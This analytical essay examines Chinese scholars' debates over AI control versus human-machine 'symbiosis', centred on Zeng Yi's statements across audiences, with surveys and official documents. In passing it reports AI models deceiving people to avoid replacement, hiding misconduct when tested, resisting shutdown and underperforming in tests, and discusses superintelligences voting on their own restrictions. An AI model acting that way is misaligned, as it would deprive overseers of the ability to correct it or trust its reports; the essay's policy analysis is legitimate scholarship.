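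Xia has other objections to alignment that don't depend on bodies. People disagree about values and change them over time, so there is no single set for an AI to copy. Choosing one set could entrench the values of whoever is already dominant, or give more power to the people who operate the AI. These are good reasons to ask who chooses an AI's values, but they don't show that an AI should choose its own.

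One of the two principles of value symbiosis is mutual benefit, under which humans and machines would each do better when the other flourished. Xia borrows from ecology the idea that two species competing for the same niche may not both survive, and suggests giving machines a different niche from humans. Designers could make machines prefer deserts to sunny plains, or have them lay bricks while humans write poetry, although so far machines can write poetry more easily than they can lay bricks. Each side would also supply something the other needed. For example, machines might process data while humans generated the electricity to run them.

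The other principle is mutual recognition, in which each side sees the other's existence and values as worthwhile in themselves. Xia thinks shared interests are not enough for peace, because people also fight over religion and ideology. Recognition requires some common ground. To respect someone's achievement as a poet, for instance, one has to belong to a culture where poetry matters. Xia would therefore give machines empathy and a world they share with humans, which is close to what Zeng wants.

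Xia doesn't rely on goodwill alone, however, and argues that humans should not let a superintelligence take over the production of all resources, or become more general than they are, in case it stops needing them. These are limits on ability, like some of the Beijing red lines, but the limit on generality is stricter than any of those. A machine that stayed within it would hardly be a superintelligence. Humans would also have to enforce the machine's dependence on them, because a machine clever enough to manage an economy's data could learn to run a power station.

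Xia declines to choose between alignment and symbiosis, arguing that alignment is a problem for today's limited AI and symbiosis a problem for superintelligence. Zeng draws a similar distinction between tools and living AI. Xia's paper ends with a choice between halting innovation and pressing ahead while managing the risks. Red lines would be a compromise, since they allow development to continue up to certain points, but Xia doesn't discuss this option.

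### A society of many intelligences

Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun, philosophers at Xiamen University, also object to human supremacy in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* (2023), but because they think humans would lose a contest with superintelligence. They call a society with a single advanced form of intelligence a "homo-intelligence society", in which any new form destroys and replaces the old one. In a "hetero-intelligence society", several forms live together and benefit from one another. Wang and Ma want humans to give up the position that AI may only obey them, and to make a hetero-intelligence society the long-term goal of AI development.

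Wang and Ma list nine kinds of being that might appear in the society they describe, including enhanced humans, robots, swarms and virtual people. Zeng's society also has nine kinds of member, but his include animals and plants. The most important similarity is that Wang and Ma also think AI could have moral standing. They rely on the philosopher John Searle's account of how people create social facts, such as who holds an office, by declaring them. In their view, humans have moral standing because they are self-aware, act independently and can declare that they have it, and an AI with the same abilities could also declare that it has moral standing.

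This argument is weak. On Searle's account, a declaration works only if other people accept it, which is why nobody becomes mayor just by announcing it. Humans would still have to decide whether to accept the AI's claim, and a declaration gives them no reason to accept it. The argument also seems to leave out babies, who can't declare anything.

Wang and Ma use evolution and game theory to show that coexistence is possible, but they don't specify a game. Salib and Goldstein show with a model that each side may still do better by attacking, even when both could gain from peace. Their remedy is repeated trade and enforceable contracts, and Wang and Ma offer nothing comparable.

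Wang and Ma reject permanent obedience for AI, but they support regulation. They want governments to pass laws that place necessary limits on AI development, and independent committees to review its ethics, as they do in medicine. They also recommend cultivating compassion in AI early, which they think would probably prevent extinction or enslavement, though they give little evidence for this. They would gradually shift the emphasis from blocking dangers to channelling them.

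In *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, Sun and Wang argue for partnership because they fear AI's influence. They worry that AI could start passing its values to humans, beginning with deception, then leading humans to surrender their authority, and ending in a kind of colonisation by machines. They propose treating humans and AI as two subjects in balance. They would keep alignment, but base it on prior agreement about matters such as what each side is and how it understands the world.

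Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, shares some philosophers' doubts about complete control. He has said that if people want intelligent machines, they "cannot make them completely obey human 'control'" (Logogram's translation), and he thinks such machines need some freedom and initiative. But he still recommends supervision of AI throughout its development and legal constraints on misuse.

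### A contract that both binds and connects

The philosopher Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University comes closest to Zeng in trying to combine the two ideas. Yang and Zhou (2024), in *Superintelligence*, argue that people should consider the fate of machines as well as their own. They propose a contract between humans and superintelligence that would set boundaries and help each side understand and shape the other. The contract would serve the purposes that Zeng divides between his symbiosis principles and the red lines.

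A year later, Yang emphasised control. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, reviews several ways to prevent a catastrophe. Critics often find Yoshua Bengio's proposed "scientist AI" too idealistic. Superalignment, the attempt to align a superintelligence, has a sound basis but requires the weak to defeat the strong. Feeding models synthetic data until their performance collapses might slow the arrival of superintelligence, but the idea is controversial. Yang proposes that a superintelligence should treat humans as ends. If humans ordered its shutdown or destruction, it would shut itself down without trying to change their minds or copying itself to survive.

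Yang's rule is stricter than Zeng's principles. The imaginary water AGI might have broken it just by asking its engineers to save a copy. But the rule works only if the machine accepts it, so it is closer to intrinsic alignment than to an outside safeguard. It also needs to specify whose orders count, since a thief who wanted to black out a city could order a shutdown.

The contract appears again in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan report on artificial superintelligence (ASI) for a forum at that year's World AI Conference. An AI would monitor its own work for moral conflicts that its rules don't settle, partly by noticing when its predictions became unusually poor. If one rule required it to break down a door to rescue someone but another protected the owner's property, it would label the action as both required and forbidden,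 suspend it and refer the case to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public. The committee's decision would become a new rule.

The procedure leaves the final decision to humans, but it is so slow that the person behind the door might die before the committee met. The authors also aim to detect at least 90% of such conflicts. That rate would be encouraging in an ordinary product, but in a superintelligence it could leave one in ten conflicts undetected.

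Elsewhere in the report, humans no longer seem to make the final decision. The Chinese edition describes an "ethicist AI" that would test the contract against extreme scenarios and call the parties together when it found a flaw. In votes on revisions, a superintelligence would count for as much as a person who had refused all AI enhancement. The authors reason that unequal votes would turn the contract into a command, which humans would be too weak to enforce, but humans that weak couldn't enforce a contract either. It is also unclear which decision would stand if the voters changed a rule that the human committee wanted to keep. Zeng's plan has the same problem, because he too wants shared law-making and a final human decision.

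The Fudan authors recognize that their solution is fragile. They write that people could put a superintelligence in a cage and soon find the cage open, or sign a contract with it and find every line open to reinterpretation. They prefer the contract because the parties can revise it. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), which announces a book by Yang, includes an endorsement also warning that all the response strategies "may prove ineffective".

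Yang and colleagues make a better case for acting early. They retell an old Chinese story about a physician who warns a duke that he has a disease just beneath the skin. The duke ignores him until the disease has reached the marrow and nobody can treat it. From this they conclude that governments should respond to AI risks while those risks are still small, which is also a good reason to agree on red lines before superintelligence exists.

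### Does either belief lead to the other?

Scholars can support limits on AI without believing in symbiosis. Zhang would make robots subordinates, and Liu and colleagues would fix an AGI's basic values. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering also argues for human control in *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (China Daily, 2026). None of these positions depends on whether a machine could be alive or have rights, and people can have good reason to restrain a dangerous system either way.

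Scholars who believe in symbiosis also seem to favor some limits on AI. Xia would keep a superintelligence dependent on humans, Wang and Ma want legal restrictions, and Yang expects it to shut down on command. This makes sense, because a machine powerful and independent enough to be a partner could also be dangerous. But these are academics who write about AI risk, and less cautious enthusiasts may publish elsewhere.

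Supporting some limits is also a weaker position than supporting red lines that no benefit can override. Wang and Ma's laws could loosen as trust grew, and the Fudan contract would let a superintelligence vote on its own restrictions. Someone who wants every rule to be negotiable would need a further reason to sign the Beijing statement. Zeng gives one in his 2024 argument for an outside safeguard.

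The split between signatories and symbiosis authors may partly reflect their professions. The closed-door Beijing meeting brought together mainly AI scientists, company heads and policy experts, while most symbiosis authors are philosophers. Their absence from the Beijing list is therefore poor evidence that they would have refused to sign.

Zeng's combination of views is less unusual than the signature lists suggest, but he still has to defend it. Many of his fellow signatories would ask why a machine they must restrain could also have claims on them, and the scholars who write about symbiosis would ask why a partner could never renegotiate some of the rules. An argument that satisfied one group might not satisfy the other.

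## Whether the message changes with the audience

Zeng has mostly made the same argument to advocates of control and advocates of partnership, so it has to satisfy both. He warned of danger on all six occasions compared below, in Beijing as well as abroad, and he gave his fullest description of a symbiotic society to an American senator. His audience seems to affect smaller matters, such as how much delay he asks for and which countries he holds responsible.

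### What the audience reading predicts

If Zeng changes his message with the audience, the simplest pattern would be that he talks about partnership to Chinese audiences and about extinction to foreign ones. A suspicious reader could say he wants warnings to slow American laboratories and talk of harmony to keep Chinese people willing to use AI. But he could also tailor his message the opposite way, stressing control in Beijing to please officials who want technology to be controllable, and partnership in the West to please some foreigners who expect a Chinese scientist to offer wisdom about harmony.

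A milder version of the claim is that he believes the same things everywhere and changes only which he mentions first. Nearly every public speaker does this, and it wouldn't make either message insincere. Supporting the stronger versions would require evidence that he tells one audience something he keeps from the other, or that he gives them incompatible advice.

Differences in topic complicate any comparison between audiences. A scientist invited by the Security Council to discuss peace will talk about weapons, and one lecturing to students will talk about the future, whatever the nationality of the listeners. The most useful cases are therefore those in which two audiences received the same words or sat in the same room.

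### Six occasions

| Date and occasion | Language | Main audience | Danger and control | Partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, UN Security Council | English | Diplomats | AI could cause human extinction; humans must control weapons | People may need to treat other species differently |
| March 2024, Concordia AI interview | Published in English | Mainly foreign readers | Superintelligence will see humans as humans see ants | Unclear |
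| September 2024, seminar in Beijing | Summary in English | Officials, Chinese and foreign experts | Every country faces AI risks it can't fully anticipate | None reported |
| November 2025, Peking University lecture | Write-up in English | Students, many from abroad | AI already threatens people and may become an adversary | AI may become a partner |
| January 2026, *People's Daily* interview | Chinese, with English excerpts in February | Chinese readers, then foreign ones | Failed alignment and loss of control are the core risk; slow down | AI should develop its own empathy |
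| April 2026, panel with Senator Sanders | English | American politicians and public | Stop superintelligence | Humans and AI should form a "symbiotic society" |

In a speech about war at the Security Council, Zeng said that AI could cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term. In the text that the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance published, he then added that people may need to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment, which is one of the main ideas of his symbiosis principles. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, ran the whole briefing the next day.

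The interview with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, is harder to classify. MIRI quotes its comparison with ants and Zeng's remark that "many people" expect superintelligence to compete with humans for resources, a fear that may not be his own. At the April 2026 panel, Sanders read out a passage in which Zeng starts from the same comparison and concludes that humans are the biggest obstacle to coexistence. Zeng replied that he says this in most of his talks. He therefore usually seems to use the comparison to introduce an argument for treating other species better, as well as to give a warning.

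The September 2024 seminar was only partly domestic. *Theoretical seminar on advancing global cyber community held in Beijing* (Xinhua, 2024) mentions experts from South Korea, Britain, France, Switzerland and Australia. The host was the World Internet Conference. Its chairman, Zhuang Rongwen, who also heads China's internet regulator, spoke at the seminar, according to *Cyberspace needs community with a shared future, not hegemony* (Jiang, 2024). This mixed audience would have made it hard to tell officials one thing and foreigners another.

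According to the World Internet Conference's *AI risk prevention and safety governance are not about countries competing* (2024), Zeng argued that countries work on AI risk because each faces dangers it can't fully anticipate, not to gain international influence. Someone seeking influence would say the same, so his denial proves little. But the statement he signed at the Venice meeting, which opened two days later, was also about risks that all countries share.

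He spoke to Peking University's Yenching Academy, which recruits most of its students from abroad. According to the academy, he told a student who asked about imminent threats that existing systems already pose substantive ones. He imagined an AI that was ordered to finish a computation at any cost and eliminated humans to monopolise the computers, and he worried about hackers taking over humanoid robots.

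He also told the students what he called a "true case" of a military AI turning on an officer who tried to stop it. The published account gives no date, place or source. The story closely resembles one that an American air force colonel told in 2023 about a simulated drone, which he later said was a thought experiment, so it is not evidence of anything an AI has done. Zeng's decision to tell it does suggest that he was not trying to reassure people in Beijing, and that he can be too ready to believe an alarming story.

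The Sanders panel is the clearest evidence against a simple account of how the message changes with the audience. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) dates it to the evening of 29 April in Washington, already the next morning for Zeng and Xue Lan in China. The subject was existential risk, and the senator asked questions that invited alarm. Zeng expressed some alarm himself. In the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, he speaks of stopping superintelligence because nobody has a practical way to make it safe enough.

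Later, though, Zeng "respectfully" disagreed with another panellist, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, about how bad the future would be, even though he could have pleased this audience by agreeing. Krueger had drawn a gloomy lesson from the way humans treat animals. Zeng thought that people could become more humane, teach AI to be "super altruistic" and live with it and other species in a symbiotic society.

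Zeng also discusses the more speculative side of partnership in English. Faggella's podcast interview with him, *Exploring 'Virtue' and Goodness Through Posthuman Minds*, covers what kinds of intelligence should come after humanity. Most of his symbiosis texts are in English too, and he gave the talk "From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI" at an event in Japan. This suggests that he does not mean his message of partnership mainly for a Chinese audience.

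The intended audience included foreigners on at least five of the six occasions, so most of the table can't show what he tells an exclusively Chinese audience. The *People's Daily* interview is the best evidence of that.

### One interview in two languages

Peng Fei, a commentator at the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, interviewed Zeng for the issue of 9 January 2026. Five weeks later, *China Daily*, the state newspaper for foreign readers, published excerpts in English. Readers of the two versions would get different impressions.

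| Subject | Chinese original, January | English excerpts, February |
|---|---|---|
| Core risk | Failed alignment and loss of control | Not named as the core risk, though small differences in goals could lead to catastrophe |
| Present-day models | Some deceive people to avoid replacement, and hide misconduct when they notice a test | Omitted |
| Human data | AI will inevitably learn bad conduct from it, which makes loss of control likelier | Omitted |
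| Safety | Part of the model's "genes", which nobody can delete and the model can't violate | Part of its "genes" |
| Countries with a greater duty to prevent reckless development | Developed countries with advanced technology | Countries with advanced AI |
| AI's own empathy and altruism | Included | Included |
| Pace | Better to slow down a little | Better to slow down a little |

The Chinese version is more alarming than the English one. It says that existing models deceive people and that superintelligence would probably be worse, while the English version raises only the general worry that a superintelligence might turn out malevolent. If the message were simply tailored to its audience, the English version would be expected to be the more alarming of the two.

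China Daily's editors presumably made the cuts, perhaps only to save space. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what each newspaper was willing to print than of Zeng's intentions. Still, he gave the starker interview to the Party's own newspaper, whose readers include many officials.

The wording on responsibility does fit the idea that the message changes with the audience. The Chinese version puts most of the extra duty on the West, because China classes itself as a developing country. Peng had led up to this by saying that some developed countries were racing towards superintelligence with the accelerator "to the floor". The English version is more even-handed, because it also puts the extra duty on China, which is one of the two leading powers in AI.

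In both versions, Zeng pairs slowing down with giving AI its own morality. For short-term problems such as leaks of private information, he recommends repeatedly attacking, defending and evaluating a model. On superintelligence, he told the Party's readers roughly what he and his colleagues had written in their 2025 paper on co-alignment, that human feedback probably won't work and that AI needs its own empathy.

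In the interview, however, he never mentions that paper's points about an AI's privacy, its right to exist or its part in making laws, and he didn't raise them on the Sanders panel either. At Peking University he said only that a philosopher's question about humanity's responsibilities towards AI had stayed with him. The most demanding parts of symbiosis seem to appear mainly in his principles and papers, which specialists read, while the public in China and abroad hears the gentler idea of an altruistic machine. His message differs more clearly between specialists and the public than between Chinese and foreign audiences.

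### How far the warnings reached people in China

When the Beijing signatories presented their red lines to Chinese officials, the group also discussed existential risk, according to the organisers' *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI, also attended. The organisers don't name the officials, so their influence is hard to judge.

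Chinese readers could find much of the content in their own language. Ya-Qin Zhang repeated two of the Beijing lines almost word for word in a Chinese text that June. After the Venice meeting, Tsinghua AIR's *AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), reposted from a public account about the dialogues, described the statement in Chinese, including the warnings that losing control of AI could be catastrophic for all humanity and that scientists didn't yet have the means to control advanced systems. In May 2026, more than a month after the London meeting, Tsinghua AIR reported on its declaration in the same way. The warnings were not hidden from Chinese speakers, though a research institute's website reaches far fewer people than a newspaper does.

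State-backed institutions also joined the later campaign. The Global Call for AI Red Lines lists BAAI, the company Z.ai and Zeng's own institute among its supporting organisations. All three deal with Chinese regulators every day and would be unlikely to sign something they expected officials to resent.

Xue Lan has also discussed these risks in the Party's newspaper. According to Pekingnology (2026), *People's Daily* published an interview with him at the end of July 2026 under a headline about AI's challenge to human agency. Xue had signed in Beijing and sat on the Sanders panel with Zeng, so the newspaper's editors knowingly gave space to people associated with foreign warnings.

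Logogram argues more generally against the idea that Chinese scientists discuss AI risk to impress or mislead foreigners. Many of the statements it cites are speeches that the scientists gave in Chinese, to Chinese audiences, with no publicity abroad, so they are unlikely to be propaganda for foreigners. The article is about Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, not Zeng, whose record is much more international.

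Logogram is more skeptical of motives, suggesting that some experts may talk about safety to join what looks like a global class of farsighted technologists. This seems most likely when their interest is recent and shallow. Zeng was warning about catastrophic risks on the way to superintelligence by 2020 and has since written long papers on the subject, so the suspicion applies less to him than to most.

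### What Chinese respondents told Zeng's group

Zeng's group has tried twice to find out what the Chinese public thinks about AI, which would help in judging whether he tells that public what it wants to hear. For *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) collected 1,032 valid answers between May and July 2021. They used "strong AI" to cover both AGI and superintelligence. They shared the online questionnaire through WeChat, partly among friends. More than half the respondents worked in AI or other natural sciences, and 63 held honours from Chinese AI and computing bodies.

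| Opinion | All respondents | Respondents with academic honours |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI should be developed | 77% | 79% |
| It poses an existential risk to humans | 68% | 72% |
| It can coexist harmoniously with humans | About 69% | 69% |
| Humans are willing to coexist harmoniously with it | About 69% | 76% |

If 68% of respondents think strong AI poses an existential risk and 69% think it can coexist with humans, the two figures add up to 137%, so at least 37% must believe both. By the same reasoning, at least 45% think that strong AI poses an existential risk and that people should develop it anyway. These minimums are approximate because respondents could skip questions, but some respondents evidently didn't see the two halves of Zeng's outlook as opposites.

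The survey's wording makes it easier to accept both claims, because something can pose a risk and still be able to live in harmony with people. The survey doesn't show how likely respondents thought either outcome was. Some remarked that coexistence would depend mainly on humans, which is also Zeng's view. But his researchers recruited people partly through their own contacts, so this may only show that people connected to him share his views.

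Zeng's second survey was a response to the 2023 pause letter. By 4 April 2023, less than two weeks after the date on the letter, 566 people had replied online. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, reports that about 33% supported a pause of some kind, 31% opposed one, and 30% thought it wouldn't work. But 91% wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model that serves the public.

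Among people who opposed the pause, 83% still supported the framework. Support was slightly lower, at 81%, among those who worked on large models and would have to comply with it. But it is easy to support a framework when nobody has said what it would require. Of the same respondents, 86% expected large models to have a positive effect on society.

TIME (2023) later gave the 91% figure and described the second survey as one of "the Chinese public", which overstates how representative it was. The 566 respondents were people with an interest in the subject. About four months after ChatGPT's release, 92% of them had already heard of giant AI models and 85% had used them.

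A survey that Zeng had no part in found much less concern about extinction. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Peking and Tsinghua universities in April 2024, through online forums open only to students there. Only 17% agreed that AI could pose an extinction-level threat, while 64% disagreed. More students opposed a six-month pause (43%) than favoured one (35%), but about 85% wanted the government to regulate AI.

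Differences in the questions probably explain part of the gap between 68% and 17%. Zeng and Sun asked about AI that at least matches humans in every respect, while Corvino and Li asked about machines with AI in general, and a third of their students doubted that AI would ever become more intelligent than people. When the students ranked the risks from AI, existential risk still received the second-most first choices, after surveillance and loss of privacy. But when they ranked possible causes of human extinction, AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics.

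Corvino and Li also warn that people under an authoritarian government may give answers they think the state would like. They paid the students through WeChat, so each had to submit an identifier. This risk matters most for the question about regulation, and less for the one about extinction, where the state had no obvious preferred answer.

The students were least concerned about the welfare of AI systems. A speaker who wanted to please them would have praised AI's benefits and called for government regulation, without mentioning extinction or the moral claims of machines. Nineteen months later, at one of the students' two universities, Zeng spoke about AI as a possible adversary and asked whether humans should protect ants. He doesn't seem to have been trying to please his listeners, though he may have misjudged them.

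### Harmony and control in official documents

Chinese officials were calling for both harmony and control well before Zeng signed any statement on extinction risk. The 2019 national governance principles begin with harmony, including harmony between people and machines, and later require AI to be secure and controllable. The principles were instructions for Chinese developers, so officials weren't combining the two ideas to please two countries.

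Officials have also spoken abroad about keeping AI under control. At the July 2023 Security Council meeting that Zeng briefed, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button, as MIRI records. His warning was similar to Zeng's, but only Zeng spoke of extinction.

By 2026 control had become more prominent. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, Xi Jinping called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency responses to ensure that AI is "always under human control". In September TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity and AI standards, published version 3.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*. According to MIRI, the committee said AI was trending towards recursive self-improvement and asked whether its development might exceed human control. It also listed deception and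 disobedience as risks, and covered reports of models resisting shutdown and deliberately doing badly in tests.

Two of the Beijing red lines cover self-improvement and deception. The scientists who presented those lines to officials in 2024 may have partly influenced the committee, but it could also have taken the idea from published research or from the industry reports it covered. MIRI selects statements of alarm, so its quotations don't show how much of either text was about economic development.

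All six of Zeng's statements in the table came before Xi's speech, so he can't have been following it. He may have been following an older official line, but that would make his enthusiasm for partnership hard to explain, because "harmony" in the official documents means a good relationship with a useful technology. China Daily's *Humans must retain control of AI's development* (2026), an interview with the former vice-minister of science Li Meng, includes a prediction that companion robots may be among the first to enter people's homes, but even a companion robot can fit this official meaning, since it can keep somebody company without having any standing in society.

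Zeng wants superintelligence to join society and help write its laws. This is hard to reconcile with Xi's wording, in which humans always control AI, so that wording leaves less room for Zeng's principles than the 2019 document did. If he took his cue from official language, he would have a strong reason to emphasise red lines in Beijing and save symbiosis for foreigners. In his *People's Daily* interview, he said a lot about loss of control and nothing about AI's rights, which is closer to this pattern than to the simple version. But he didn't mention those rights in Washington either.

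### Reasons to expect some tailoring

The best institutional evidence that the message changes with the audience is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Zeng helps lead. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that leading Chinese institutions launched it at the AI Action Summit in France and presented it as China's counterpart to similar bodies abroad. The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 paper on the association describes its role as mainly foreign-facing. Its leaders represent China in international discussions, whereas the British institute, for example, tests models itself.

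People in such a role have an incentive to use their foreign counterparts' vocabulary of catastrophic risk, evaluation and loss of control, and to make Chinese policy look responsible. On the Sanders panel, Zeng returned to an earlier question about children to describe new Chinese rules for AI that imitates people. In *People's Daily*, he likewise recommended China's Global AI Governance Initiative to the world. He promoted his government's policies to both audiences, so this part of his message didn't change.

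The association can't explain his signatures in any case, because he had signed the extinction statement and the Beijing red lines before it existed.

Western co-authorship probably matters more. Bengio and Russell helped convene the meetings that produced the IDAIS statements, and a joint text can contain only what all its signatories will accept. Some of them would have been reluctant to accept symbiosis with living machines. Yao or Ya-Qin Zhang might also have objected, so the difference is between co-authors and not simply between China and the West. Zeng's own 2024 paper also uses the language of red lines, although no joint declaration required it.

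Some of the cooperation takes place through Chinese organisations. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* lists Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge first among its contributors, ahead of Alibaba and BAAI, although the list is supposed to be alphabetical by organisation, so they presumably had leading roles. Chinese and British scholars wrote the report together for a body chaired by China's internet regulator, so it isn't obvious whether its audience is domestic or foreign.

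Limits on speech are harder to measure because they show up in what people don't say. Logogram expects prudent Chinese experts to keep quiet about beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, but to have considerable freedom where the leadership hasn't settled on an opinion. It probably hadn't settled on one about the future status of superintelligence when Zeng wrote his principles. Now that Xi has said AI should always be under human control, the idea of humans and machines making laws together may become more sensitive. If Zeng drops it from his Chinese statements over the next few years but keeps it in his English ones, there will be a much stronger case that his message changes with the audience.

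State media can print disagreement about the pace of AI, at least in English. In April 2023, China Daily's *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* discussed the pause letter a few days after leading Chinese technology companies had said they wanted no pause or slowdown.

Foreign advocates also quote selectively. MIRI's memo on China quotes Zeng three times without mentioning symbiosis. It includes his line from the Security Council briefing about giving superintelligence reasons to protect humankind, but ends the quotation just before he suggests that people change how they treat other species. It also quotes his remark on the Sanders panel that there is no practical way to make superintelligence safe, but leaves out his disagreement with Krueger. The quotations are accurate, but an American official who read only the memo would misunderstand what Zeng hopes for.

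Others who were not campaigning for anything made similar selections. The United Nations' short summary of his briefing kept the extinction risk but left out the remark about other species. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, also put the danger in its headline. A warning of extinction is easier to report than a theory about empathy and ants. Sanders was an exception, as he read out the passage on coexistence. Much of the apparent difference between Zeng's foreign and domestic messages may therefore come from what others choose to quote.

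### Stopping, or slowing down a little

Most of the differences between Zeng's statements come from which beliefs he emphasizes rather than from dropping or contradicting any of them. He talked to the Security Council about weapons, to the Beijing seminar about risks that all countries share, and to Sanders, who had asked him to explain the ants, about empathy.

In 2023 he described AGI as living, and in 2026 he described it as a tool, which looks more like a change of position. The change looks smaller in the Chinese original, where he says that what people *currently call* AGI generally means an information-processing tool. He may have been reporting how others use the word without taking back his own definition. Either way, he still seems to believe that some future machine will be close to a living being.

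The signatories of the Beijing statement wanted developers to demonstrate that their systems won't cross the red lines, if possible with mathematical proof. But on the Sanders panel in Washington, Zeng said that the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing may rule out a proof that any AI is 100% safe. That doesn't follow, because Gödel and Turing showed only that no single method can settle every mathematical question or predict what every program will do. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs. Proof was also only one of several kinds of evidence the signatories had in mind, so Zeng hasn't gone back on what he signed. He now appears to want developers to make AI as safe as they can before going further, without expecting certainty.

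The strongest sign that he may adjust his message to his audience is how much delay he recommends. In January he told Chinese readers that it would be better to slow down a little and lay a solid foundation for safety. In April he told Americans that "we should stop superintelligence". A laboratory could follow the January advice by spending longer on tests, but following the April advice would mean abandoning its goal of building superintelligence, at least for now.

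The two messages aren't quite incompatible. Zeng told Sanders that he opposed the present design of powerful AI, not powerful AI itself, and that a scientific breakthrough might still make a "super altruistic" machine possible. In *People's Daily* he said that nobody should weaken a model's safeguards to keep it capable. If nobody can yet make superintelligence safe, a developer who followed that rule strictly would also have to stop. But readers have to infer this from the rule, and the phrase "slow down a little" doesn't encourage them to.

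When Zeng referred to stopping, he also described the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence as a statement that he, Max Tegmark and Xue Lan had all supported, so he very probably signed it. Chinese readers could not have learned this from his January interview. Peng introduced the statement as a call to postpone superintelligence, which is milder than a prohibition, and asked why so many well-known people had signed. In the printed answer, Zeng explained what everyone was worried about but didn't say that he had signed.
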